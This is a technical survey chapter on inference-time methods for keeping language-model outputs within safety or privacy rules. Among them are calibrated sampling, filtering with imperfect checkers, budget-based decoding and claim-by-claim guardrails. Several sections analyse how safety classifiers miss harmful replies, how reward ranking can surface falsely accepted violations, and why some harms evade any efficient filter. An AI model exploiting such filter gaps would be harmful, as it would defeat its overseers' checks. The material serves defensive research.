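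Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, therefore choose the number of draws from data. Their method is for open-ended questions and aims to include at least one correct answer in a set of samples. It works as follows:

1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, and draw up to M samples for each.
2. For every sample size s up to M, count the questions for which none of the first s samples is correct.
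3. Convert each count into an upper limit on the true failure rate, using the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact statistical bound for yes-or-no outcomes.
4. Choose the smallest s whose limit is at most α, the failure rate that the user accepts.
5. If even M samples do not meet α, abstain.

The limit accounts for the size of the calibration set. If none of 100 questions fails, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes at least 299 questions, even if none fails.

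The abstention in the last step applies to the whole task at the chosen risk level. It means the system cannot guarantee a failure rate of α, and it does not identify which questions will fail.

Once the system is in use, nobody has the correct answers to check against, so a second stage removes unreliable candidates. It discards answers whose probability under the model is too low, and calibrates the threshold so that this step loses all the correct answers for at most a share β of the questions that had one. The combined failure rate is then at most

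1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

On TriviaQA, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 limit the failure rate to 14.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B failed on 13.2% of questions on average. Filtering with β = 0.10 reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. TRON, an earlier method that assumes enough sampling always produces a correct answer, failed on more than 6% of questions in one test with a 3% target. On CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, the combined tests used α = 0.25, so even with β = 0.05 the guarantee allowed failure on almost 29% of questions.

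The first stage would work just as well for a whole-output constraint, with "allowed" in place of "correct". A correct checker would make the second stage unnecessary. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so certain kinds of question could still fail every time. It also assumes that future questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. Users who deliberately look for prompts with a low allowed mass violate this assumption.

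### Mixing candidates with a safe fallback

A system can also include the fallback among the candidates from the start. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, give every candidate a score for helpfulness and another for risk. Let M_i be how much more helpful candidate i is than the fallback, and Δ_i how much riskier. The system then chooses the probability π_i of returning each candidate by solving a linear program, a standard and quickly solvable type of optimisation problem:

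maximise the sum of π_i × M_i, subject to the sum of π_i × Δ_i ≤ T

The fallback has a value of zero on both scales. If the risk budget T is zero or more, the system may therefore always return the fallback, and it returns anything else only if that improves expected helpfulness while staying within T.

The budget limits the average risk of the mixture, so individual replies can exceed it. Suppose the hospital assigns a risk of 1 to forbidden replies and 0 to allowed replies and the fallback. It rates NFD, which is forbidden, as more helpful than AFD, the most helpful allowed reply. With T = 0.05, the program returns NFD 5% of the time and AFD the other 95%. The average risk stays within the budget, but a user who receives NFD still sees a violation. To enforce the rule on every reply, the hospital has to set T = 0, which makes the program equivalent to an ordinary filter that returns the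 most helpful allowed candidate.

The method is more useful when risk is a matter of degree and the scores are uncertain. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every risk score is within ε of its true value, a mixture that meets the stricter budget T − 2ε also meets T under the true scores. The margin is 2ε because both the candidate's score and the fallback's can be wrong. The guarantee depends on a reliable estimate of ε, which could come, for example, from repeating the scoring or comparing the scores with human judgments.

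Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the method on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests with 16 candidate replies each, labelled by people as safe or unsafe. When LLaMA-2-7B scored the candidates, the mixture gave unsafe replies an average probability of 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative. When the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored them, the mixture's average was 41.5%, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. They attribute this failure to poorly calibrated scores.

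In another test, several selection rules used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. A separate model rated how informative the safe refusals were on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Selection rule | Requests with a safe selection, out of 440 | Average probability of an unsafe reply | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk score | 436 | 15.7% | 1.99 |
| Most helpful with a risk score up to 0.5 | 284 | 18.0% | 2.02 |
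| Most helpful with a risk score up to 0.1 | 392 | 10.9% | not reported |
| Safety Game | 419 | 15.5% | 2.11 |

Safety Game produced the most informative refusals, but its advantage over a simple threshold is less clear than Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest. They write that the best threshold made 338 safe selections, 81 fewer than their method, but their detailed results list 392. The stricter threshold also gave unsafe replies a lower average probability. The test set the budget T to −2, although the theory assumes it is at least zero. With a negative budget, a mixture must score as less risky than the fallback. The fallback alone therefore fails the constraint, and the system returns it only when no mixture meets the constraint.

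Including a fallback did not make the system refuse much more often. On 100 ordinary or mildly sensitive requests about subjects such as medicine, tax and passwords, it returned the fallback three times.

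## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Filtering can return the best allowed output or an exact conditional sample if the checker is perfect. Real checkers make mistakes, so filtering guarantees only that the reply passed the check. For example, if the hospital's software doesn't recognise a patient's nickname, it passes a reply that combines the nickname with a diagnosis, and the system counts this violation as a success.

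A false acceptance is a forbidden output that the checker passes, and a false rejection is an allowed output that it blocks. Papers use "false positive" for either error, depending on whether the checker's positive verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". False acceptances let violations reach users, while false rejections cause extra sampling and unnecessary abstentions.

### How often checkers are wrong

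Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested whether models resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. A combination of language models judged the replies. It passed 16.4% of the replies that humans had labeled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those labeled safe, the best balance among the combinations tested.

These rates can't have held in the benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and most hazardous ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the replies to jailbreak prompts. Error rates measured on one set of replies may therefore be wrong for another.

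Results for widely used safety classifiers vary just as much. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of content moderation in specialised fields, Llama Guard 3 missed 43.3% of unsafe replies on average across five public test sets, ranging from 12.5% to 69.2%. ShieldGemma, a similar classifier, missed 55.3% on average. Ray found that Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the hidden instructions in AgentDojo. Llama Guard 3 was built to recognise harmful content, and this ability carried over only partly to agents' actions.

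### Returning the first reply that passes

Suppose a system draws replies until one passes. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts an allowed reply drawn from the model, and f the probability that it accepts a forbidden one. By Bayes' rule, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show in equivalent form, the chance that the returned reply is forbidden is

f(1 − Z) / (aZ + f(1 − Z))

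where Z is again the allowed mass. Suppose the hospital's checker passes every allowed reply but also misses 10% of the replies that contain a name and a diagnosis, because of how they are worded. With Z = 0.58, the returned reply is forbidden with probability 0.042 / 0.622, or about 6.8%, compared with 42% without a filter. For a prompt with an allowed mass of only 0.01, the same checker returns a forbidden reply 91% of the time.

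False rejections also raise the share of returned replies that are forbidden, because fewer allowed replies pass. With the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured, 16% of the hospital's returned replies would be forbidden, compared with 11% if the checker made no false rejections.

Let ε = f(1 − Z) be the probability that a single draw is a false acceptance. The chance that N draws include at least one is then

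1 − (1 − ε)^N

In the hospital example, ε is 0.042, so ten draws include at least one false acceptance 35% of the time. If the system stops at the first accepted reply and returns it, 6.8% of the replies it returns are forbidden, whatever the limit on draws. A higher limit still exposes users to more violations, because it turns some abstentions into replies and some of those replies are forbidden. When the allowed mass is 0.01, the user sees a violation 9.9% of the time with a limit of one draw and 62% of the time with a limit of ten.

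An exact K-best list makes the error systematic. NFD is at the top of the hospital's list, so if the checker wrongly accepts it, the system returns it every time.

Across many prompts, replies that take more attempts are also more likely to be forbidden. Suppose that half of a service's prompts have an allowed mass of 0.9 and half have 0.01, and that the checker again misses 10% of forbidden replies. About 11% of the replies accepted on the first draw are forbidden, compared with 84% of those accepted on the third. The share rises because most of the prompts that need a third draw have an allowed mass of 0.01.

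Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the unit tests supplied with the HumanEval problems as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They gave one point for each correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for each false acceptance, and deducted nothing for computation. The limit on attempts that gave the best score was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero when the deduction was more than one point. Weaker models also produced more false acceptances, so even with unlimited attempts some could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

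A stricter threshold can help if the checker gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Dorner and colleagues show that the benefit depends on the ROC curve, which plots the acceptance rate for correct outputs against the rate for incorrect ones as the threshold changes. Suppose that, at the strictest thresholds, the checker accepts allowed outputs 20 times as readily as forbidden ones. With an allowed mass of 0.1, the share of allowed replies then approaches

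20 × 0.1 / (20 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 69%

and further sampling cannot raise it. Only a checker that can accept some allowed outputs and no forbidden ones reaches 100%. This limit is also hard to predict from small tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, checkers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the system drew few samples, but a gap opened as it drew more.

### Returning the highest-scoring reply that passes

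Many systems don't stop at the first accepted reply. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a common procedure:

1. Draw N independent replies from the model.
2. Discard those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining reply with the highest score from a learned reward model, which estimates quality or helpfulness.
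4. Abstain if no reply remains.

Safety hacking means returning an output that passes the learned safety model but violates the true safety criterion. Despite the name, it can happen without an attacker or any intent by the model. The safety model passes some forbidden replies, and the reward model may then score them above acceptable ones.

Such a preference is plausible in the hospital example, because a reply that gives both the name and the diagnosis contains the most information. The table shows how often the user sees a violation if the checker misses 10% of these replies.

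| Draws | First accepted reply | Highest reward, if NFD scores highest | Highest reward, if NFD scores lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 19.3% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 6.8% | 88.3% | below 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 98.6% | below 0.1% |

Although the checker is equally accurate in all three columns, ranking makes the system much more dangerous if the reward model scores missed violations higher than allowed replies, and much safer if it does the reverse.

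Wachi and colleagues give bounds for the cases in between. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is allowed, passes the checker and has a learned reward above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the corresponding probability for false acceptances. For any t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

This is the probability that at least one false acceptance scores above t and no accepted allowed reply does, in which case the system must return a false acceptance. Similarly, for any s, the probability of safety hacking is at most

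1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N

because the system must return an allowed reply if at least one scores above s and no false acceptance does.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts some replies that have a total probability of 0.01 and score higher than every allowed reply. If t is the highest reward of any allowed reply, then Ψ_A(t) is 0 and Ψ_B(t) is 0.01, so the lower bound on the probability of safety hacking is 1 − 0.99^N. That probability is at least 0.63 with 100 draws and 0.99 with 500.

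Forbidden replies need not outscore every allowed one for this to happen. What matters is the upper tail of the rewards, meaning how often very high scores occur in each group. Safety hacking becomes almost certain as N grows if there are thresholds t_N for which

N × Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N × Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

These products are the expected numbers of draws above the threshold. With enough draws, many false acceptances then exceed some score that almost certainly no allowed reply exceeds. The condition holds, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed in both groups but spread more widely for false acceptances, and the true rewards of accepted replies lie in a limited range.

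Safety hacking can happen even when the learned models are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which each draw has an arbitrarily small probability ε of being falsely accepted, and the average errors of both learned models shrink towards zero with ε. The probability of safety hacking with N draws is still 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, this probability reaches 99% after about 4,600 draws.

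A simulation illustrates how much the violation rate depends on the tails of the learned reward distributions. Each draw was allowed and accepted with probability 0.39, falsely accepted with probability 0.01, and correctly rejected otherwise. The false acceptances had lower learned rewards on average, but those rewards varied five times as much. The share of violations among returned outputs rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the rewards varied equally in both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 draws.

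### Measurements on language models

Wachi and colleagues also tested the procedure on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They sampled 256 replies to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behaviour, as a proxy for the true safety criterion. The rates below exclude abstentions.

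| Safety filter | Reward model | Violations with 1 draw | Violations with 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first two rows use the same replies and the same filter, so the difference between them comes entirely from the ranking. With 256 draws, only 1.6% of the returned replies were violations returned because no safe reply had passed the filter. Violations that ranked above at least one safe reply made up another 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

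The rate rises with Beaver but stays far below the near-certainty in the simulation. The theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit, and 256 draws may be too few to show that behavior. The lower rate with Skywork does not guarantee that larger samples would be safe. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the figures reflect disagreement between two classifiers as well as actual harm.

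### Limiting how strongly the system favours high scores

The proposed remedy is to keep the final choice close to the filtered distribution, which is the model's distribution restricted to accepted outputs and rescaled. This is also the distribution of the first accepted reply. Let κ be the share of false acceptances in it, and let π(y) and ρ(y) be the probabilities of y under the system's final choice and the filtered distribution. The coverage coefficient is

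C = sum over all accepted y of π(y)² / ρ(y)

It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the system concentrates on fewer outputs. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a violation differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

This bound does not depend on how many replies the system draws. For example, if κ is 2.5% and C is at most 2, the probability of a violation is below about 18%.

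The idea comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which studies ranking without a safety filter. The paper proves that choosing the reply with the highest learned reward can lower true quality once N, the number of sampled replies, passes a certain point. It also proves that a method that penalizes concentration avoids this decline.

The version for filtered replies, constrained pessimistic sampling, works as follows:

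1. Draw N replies and keep those that pass the filter.
2. Clip their learned rewards to a fixed range, so that no single score can dominate.
3. Give each reply the weight max(0, (reward − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1.
4. Return one of the replies at random, in proportion to its weight.

The developer sets β. Suppose three accepted replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, λ is 0, and the system returns them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With β = 10, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, so the rewards have little influence. C is at most 1 plus the width of the clipping range divided by β.

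In the simulation with 8,192 draws, this method returned violations 1.5% of the time with β = 1 and 15.2% of the time with β = 0.02. A small β restores most of the benefit of ranking, but it also brings back the risk of returning violations.

The method can't remove false acceptances, because it has no information about which accepted replies are forbidden. Even when C is 1, the system returns a violation with probability κ, and only a better checker reduces κ. Limiting concentration can also increase violations if the reward model gives safe replies higher scores. With Skywork and 256 draws, constrained pessimistic sampling returned violations 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring reply.

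Taking the first accepted reply keeps C at 1 and requires no reward model or tuning. It suits applications where any allowed reply is good enough. Applications that also need to select for quality can use constrained pessimistic sampling.

### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that improving the checker cannot always eliminate false acceptances. For every language model, there can be a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, as long as their running time is polynomial.

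The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a preset amount of computation to solve, with no substantial shortcut even on many processors. Cryptographers have proposed several candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions, as is usual in cryptography.

This worst-case theorem shows that some combination of model and harm defeats every efficient filter, but not that any deployed model does. Its measure of harm may also take far longer to compute than either the model or the filter can run. Ball and colleagues have in mind consequences that become clear only later, such as those of a complex business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They conclude that external filters can't make an untrusted model safe in general. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and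 colleagues, 2026), adds that auditors should therefore have access to a model's internals, such as its weights.

### Easy checks and useful imperfect ones

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. Many whole-output constraints are similarly easy to check. A program can count syllables, add up the amounts on a receipt or run an automaton without error. Proof checkers, an example from Stroebl and colleagues, never accept an invalid proof. Repeated sampling is safe with such a checker, and a false rejection usually requires only another draw.

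A formal rule prevents errors only in the part of the task it formalises. The hospital's checker wrongly accepts some outputs because it fails to recognise names and diagnoses, not because it misapplies the rule. Similarly, unit tests run reliably but can miss bugs they don't cover.

For harms without a formal rule, an imperfect filter can still be useful. The formula for the first accepted reply implies that filtering lowers the share of violations whenever the checker accepts allowed replies at a higher rate than forbidden ones. In the hospital example, filtering reduces violations from 420 to about 68 per thousand returned replies, and halving the checker's miss rate would reduce them to about 35. Such a result may be good for mild rudeness but unacceptable for medical privacy.

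The operator can report such a figure as a measured rate only for the system as tested. A different reward model or a larger number of draws can change the rate even with the same checker, so the test has to cover the complete procedure with the settings used in deployment.

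## Dividing a limit on the whole output among the steps

A filter can only accept or reject a finished reply, but a decoder can enforce a rule during writing by replacing it with conditions on single steps, chosen so that any reply that meets them all also obeys the rule. For example, if a reply of ten sentences may collect at most ten risk points, a limit of one point per sentence guarantees the total. Such conditions are easy to enforce, but they are usually stricter than the original rule. Here, they exclude a reply with two points in one sentence and none in the others, even though its total is within the limit.

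### Fixed budgets and remaining budgets

In the simplest case, each part of the output has a score and the rule limits the total. The hospital rule fits this form if N and D score 1 each, everything else scores 0, and the limit is 1. NFD then scores 2 and is the only reply over the limit.

If the hospital sets each step's limit in advance, it has to divide the total limit of 1 between the first and third steps.

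| Budget for step 1 | Budget for step 3 | Replies the decoder can write | Share of the allowed mass it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | NFG, AFG | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | AFD, AFG | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | AFG | 79% |

Every division guarantees the rule, and every division makes at least one allowed reply unreachable. The first one loses AFD, the best allowed output.

A decoder that tracks the remaining budget can reach all three allowed replies. After N, the remaining budget is 0, so D would exceed it. After A, it is still 1, so D fits. This is state augmentation again, with the remaining budget as the running summary. But if the decoder only blocks tokens that would exceed the budget, it still distorts the probabilities of the allowed replies, as token masking generally does.

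Blocking every prefix whose total penalty exceeds the limit is guaranteed to preserve all allowed outputs only if no step's penalty is negative. The total then never falls, so the limit is a safety property in the formal sense. If a later correction could reduce the total, a prefix over the limit might still lead to an allowed output.

Some rules cannot be expressed with a single additive cost. For example, a rule for two patients might forbid each patient's name with that patient's own diagnosis but allow it with the other's diagnosis. Each forbidden pair must cost more than the limit, so the two names and two diagnoses must cost more than twice the limit in total. But the two allowed pairs contain the same four items and may cost at most twice the limit in total, so no assignment of costs works. A separate budget for each patient solves the problem.

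### A remaining budget inside the search

InferenceGuard is a decoding method that adds the remaining budget to the state of a language model. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, assume one model that scores how well a reply does its task and another that assigns a safety cost to each part of it. The budget z starts at the limit, and after a step with safety cost c it becomes

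z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 1, the formula is plain subtraction. The method then makes the task cost infinite whenever z is zero or less. This turns a problem with a constraint into an ordinary minimisation, to which Bellman's recursion applies. (Because a budget of exactly zero counts as overspent, the hospital would have to set its limit at, say, 1.5 instead of 1.)

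Ji and colleagues prove that if the new problem has an optimal policy (a rule for choosing tokens) with a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely, or with probability 1. Exceeding the budget has an infinite cost, so even a tiny probability of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem is about an ideal policy, which the program only approximates. It replaces the infinite cost with a large penalty and looks for good replies with a form of beam search:

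1. Sample several continuations of a fixed number of tokens.
2. Use a small neural network, the critic, to predict for each one whether the budget will last to the end and how well the finished reply will do its task.
3. Give a large penalty to continuations that the critic expects to overspend, and keep the best few.
4. Score finished replies with their actual costs.

The critic reads the language model's internal representations (its latent space) instead of the text, which keeps it small and fast. Its predictions can be wrong, so the search may drop a reply that would have stayed within the budget or keep one that exceeds it. If every continuation fails, the search draws new ones that cannot repeat the failed tokens in the same positions. When safety costs are available for unfinished text, the program can use them directly.

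In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, the budget was 10. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of replies stayed within it. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, all of them did. The Alpaca-7B result shows that the program falls short of the theorem's ideal policy, which would exceed the budget with probability zero. Both figures depend on the cost model that guided the search, so a harmful reply counts as safe if that model assigns it a low cost.

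Tracking the budget is of little use without looking ahead. Ji and colleagues added it to two methods that choose one token at a time and found it ineffective. The budget had no influence until it ran out, and by then these methods could not go back. N creates the same kind of dead end when every reply must state a diagnosis. With a penalty on cost, one of the two methods, ARGS, mostly wrote very short, unhelpful replies, because costs are additive and every further sentence could raise the total.

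### Limits on the average cost

A weaker kind of limit applies to the expected cost, which is the average over all the replies a system might give. Like the risk budget in *Safety Game*, it allows individual replies to exceed it as long as the average stays within it.

The hospital's model has an expected cost of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Multiplying each reply's probability by about 0.53 for every point of cost, then rescaling, gives the distribution closest to the model's own in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those with an expected cost of at most 1. Under this distribution, 44% of replies name the patient and 56% give a diagnosis, so the expected cost is exactly 1. However, 25% of replies are still NFD, which costs 2, and the average is 1 only because AFG, which costs 0, is equally likely.

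Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this kind of limit. They subtract a multiple of the cost c from the reward r, a score for helpfulness, and derive the best distribution over complete outputs:

π(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp((r(y) − λ × c(y)) / β)

The parameter β determines how closely the result follows the original model, and the multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. The hospital calculation is the special case in which all replies have the same reward. Raising λ never raises the expected cost, so a program can find the right value by binary search, using several sampled replies to each of a small set of calibration prompts. It then uses that λ for all later prompts.

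Chittepu and colleagues interpret the calibrated λ as the solution to the expected-cost problem when a method scores complete replies. One such method is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N samples. It only approximates the distribution above, but in their tests it met every limit the model could reach. When a method scores one token at a time, they call λ a heuristic, because computing the correct next-token probabilities would require a sum over all possible continuations.

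The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B with 20 samples per prompt. Costs can be negative, and lower means less harmful.

| Limit on the expected cost | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The limit becomes much harder to meet as it approaches the lowest average the model can achieve. No choice among the samples can meet a limit below that average.

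On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models scored the calibrated method's replies as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, another fine-tuning method, did best overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies, changing λ, even to zero, made little difference to the ratings. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini largely failed to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models.

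The average is also taken over different prompts, so a service can meet its limit overall even if every reply to one rare kind of request exceeds it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that expected costs can hide rare but severe failures. Even if only violations had a cost, no finite λ could reduce the rate of violations to zero, because the formula leaves every possible reply with some probability.

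### Limits on the distance from a safer model

The budget in *Anchored Decoding* limits how far a capable but risky model may lead the output away from a safer one. The risky model may have memorised copyrighted books, while the safe model has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text. For a combined distribution p, the limit is

D(p ‖ p_safe) = average of log(p(y) / p_safe(y)) over outputs y drawn from p ≤ K

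This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over them. The chain rule follows:

D(p ‖ p_safe) = average, over outputs drawn from p, of the sum of the divergences at each step

The divergence at a step compares the two next-token distributions after the same prefix. If the divergence at step t is at most k_t for every prefix, then the sum of the divergences along any output is at most the sum of the k_t. The average of that sum over outputs cannot be larger, so step limits k_t that add up to at most K guarantee the limit K on the whole output.

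Within each step's budget, the decoder uses the distribution closest to the risky model's. This turns out to be a weighted geometric mean, proportional to

p_risky(v)^w × p_safe(v)^(1−w)

for each token v. The program finds the largest weight w, up to 1, that fits the budget. Where the two models nearly agree, w is 1 and the risky model's probabilities remain unchanged.

With the same fixed budget k at every step, the decoder wastes whatever the easy steps leave over. *Anchored Decoding* therefore carries the unused part forward. Counting steps from 0, the budget is

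k_t = max(0, (t + 1) × k − amount spent so far − initial debt)

The initial debt is the average of the five largest log-ratios of the risky model's probability to the safe model's among the prompt's tokens, so it is larger when the prompt looks like memorised text. The debt forces the decoder to rely on the safe model early in the reply, when copying usually starts. In the tests, this scheme gave a better balance between copying and quality than either a fixed budget per step or a single pool that the decoder could use at any rate. The result may still be worse than the best distribution that satisfies the overall limit, because the decoder solves each step separately.

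A limit on the average divergence can still leave a high probability of copying. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.05, it reproduces the whole passage with probability e^−599. A distribution within a limit of K nats reproduces it with probability at most (K + ln 2) / 599. This bound is about 3.5% for K = 20 and a third for K = 200, and once K reaches 599, the limit allows a model to copy the passage every time. The experiments used between 0.1 and 20 nats per token for outputs of up to 200 tokens, so K at the full length ranged from 20 to 4,000. At the upper end of this range, evidence of protection has to come from measurements.

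A stricter version limits the largest ratio instead of the average, so that p(y) ≤ e^K × p_safe(y) for every output. With K = 20, the passage's probability is at most e^−579. The same proof works because the largest log-ratios at each step also add up. This version suits whole-output rules better. If a reference model trained on anonymised letters combined a name with a diagnosis in 1% of its replies, a budget of K = 1 would keep the rate below 2.8%. But the guaranteed limit can never be lower than the reference model's own rate. In the copyright tests, the stricter version improved the balance between copying and fluency but reduced factual accuracy.

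The main experiment paired Llama 3.1 70B, the risky model, with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, *Anchored Decoding* scored up to 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and web searches supported up to 53% of the claims in its biographies. The best competing method reached 3.77 and 44%, and the safe model alone reached 3.0 and 9%. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

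The budget can also suppress accurate statements that break no rule. This happens because the two models' predictions differ strongly not only when the larger one has memorised a novel, but also when it has learned an obscure fact that the smaller one hasn't.

### Checking one claim at a time

A decoder can also divide the text into units larger than a token. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks each claim as soon as the language model has written it. The program treats a claim as finished when it has reached a minimum length and a full stop or line break becomes probable. It then runs a guardrail model, a type of safety classifier. If the "safe" score does not exceed the other scores by a set margin, the program deletes the claim and the language model writes another. If the text makes no progress for too long, the program disturbs the language model's stored computations, for example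 with random noise, to produce something different.

Suppose each of the three steps in the hospital example is one claim. The paper's formal constraint requires every claim to pass separately. N passes because a name alone is harmless, and so does D. NFD therefore satisfies the constraint, although the hospital forbids it. The algorithm is stricter because it gives the guardrail the whole reply so far, so the guardrail can reject D when it follows N. Checking claims separately would be enough only if no combination of harmless claims were harmful under the rule being enforced.

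Kang and colleagues also assume that once a prefix fails the check, every extension of it fails too. This is true for the hospital rule but not for a rule that every claim must be followed by a source, so under the second rule the program could never write many of the allowed replies.

The hospital example contradicts one of their theorems, which states that the algorithm samples from the exact conditional distribution when the disturbances are left out. The program accepts N 60% of the time. After NF, it deletes D every time the model writes it, until the model writes G, which it keeps. It therefore returns NFG 60% of the time, as token masking does, while the exact probability is 31%.

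The error is in a sum in the proof. Let u be the probability that the guardrail rejects the next claim, and v the probability that the model writes a particular acceptable claim. Counting all possible numbers of rejections, the program eventually writes that claim with probability

v + uv + u²v + … = v / (1 − u)

The proof gives v instead. After NF, u is 0.7 and v is 0.3, so the correct value is 1. Restarting the whole reply after each rejection is ordinary rejection sampling, so it would give the exact distribution, but it would discard more text. Going back only one claim can also leave the program stuck. If the model always gave a diagnosis after a name, every new attempt after NF would fail, although AFD and AFG would still be allowed.

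The method certifies the level of risk separately, without relying on this theorem. The developer runs the complete system on calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's risk scores, and uses standard statistical bounds to calculate an upper limit on the risk. For example, if the average risk over 100 prompts is 5%, the limit at 95% confidence is about 12%. To choose among several settings, the developer divides the permitted probability of error among them and keeps those that pass.

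The theorem's proof bounds the average risk, so this is again a limit on an expected value, although the theorem is worded as if it applied to each reply. The risk is also the guardrail's own estimate, so a reply that the guardrail wrongly accepts counts as safe both during decoding and in the certificate. Kang and colleagues warn that the result depends on the guardrail's quality and may not hold for new kinds of prompts.

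The method had the lowest average risk of the six compared on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. Its average risk stayed below a target of 10% in every setting tested. Generating ten replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per request. Checking claims took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the program stored the guardrail's calculations for claims it had already accepted.

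## Predicting whether an unfinished output will comply

A remaining budget limits how much more a reply may use, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to exceed that limit. In the hospital example, a reply that begins with N has broken no rule yet, but the model will go on to break one 70% of the time. A decoder could use this probability to make N less likely from the start instead of allowing it freely or blocking it. With exact probabilities of this kind, it would sample from the exact conditional distribution. Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable for language models in general, so practical methods predict them.

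### The exact rule

The rule for exact sampling, introduced in the discussion of masking, multiplies the probability of each next token v by the continuation probability h(xv) and then rescales:

q(v | x) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

When we multiply the step probabilities of a complete output y, the continuation probability of every intermediate prefix appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves p(y) × h(y) / Z, since h of the empty prefix is the allowed mass Z. Every allowed output therefore gets probability p(y)/Z, and every forbidden output gets probability 0.

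| Prefix | Next token | Model's probability | Continuation probability | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | N | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.310 |
| none | A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.690 |
| NF | D | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NF | G | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| AF | D | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| AF | G | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

AFD, for example, gets 0.690 × 0.7 ≈ 0.483, its exact conditional probability.

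The only remaining difficulty is estimating h. Only the ratios between the estimates for competing tokens matter, since rescaling removes any common factor. If the decoder used 0.6 for N instead of 0.3, it would choose N 47% of the time. An estimate of zero is more serious because it removes every output that begins with that prefix.

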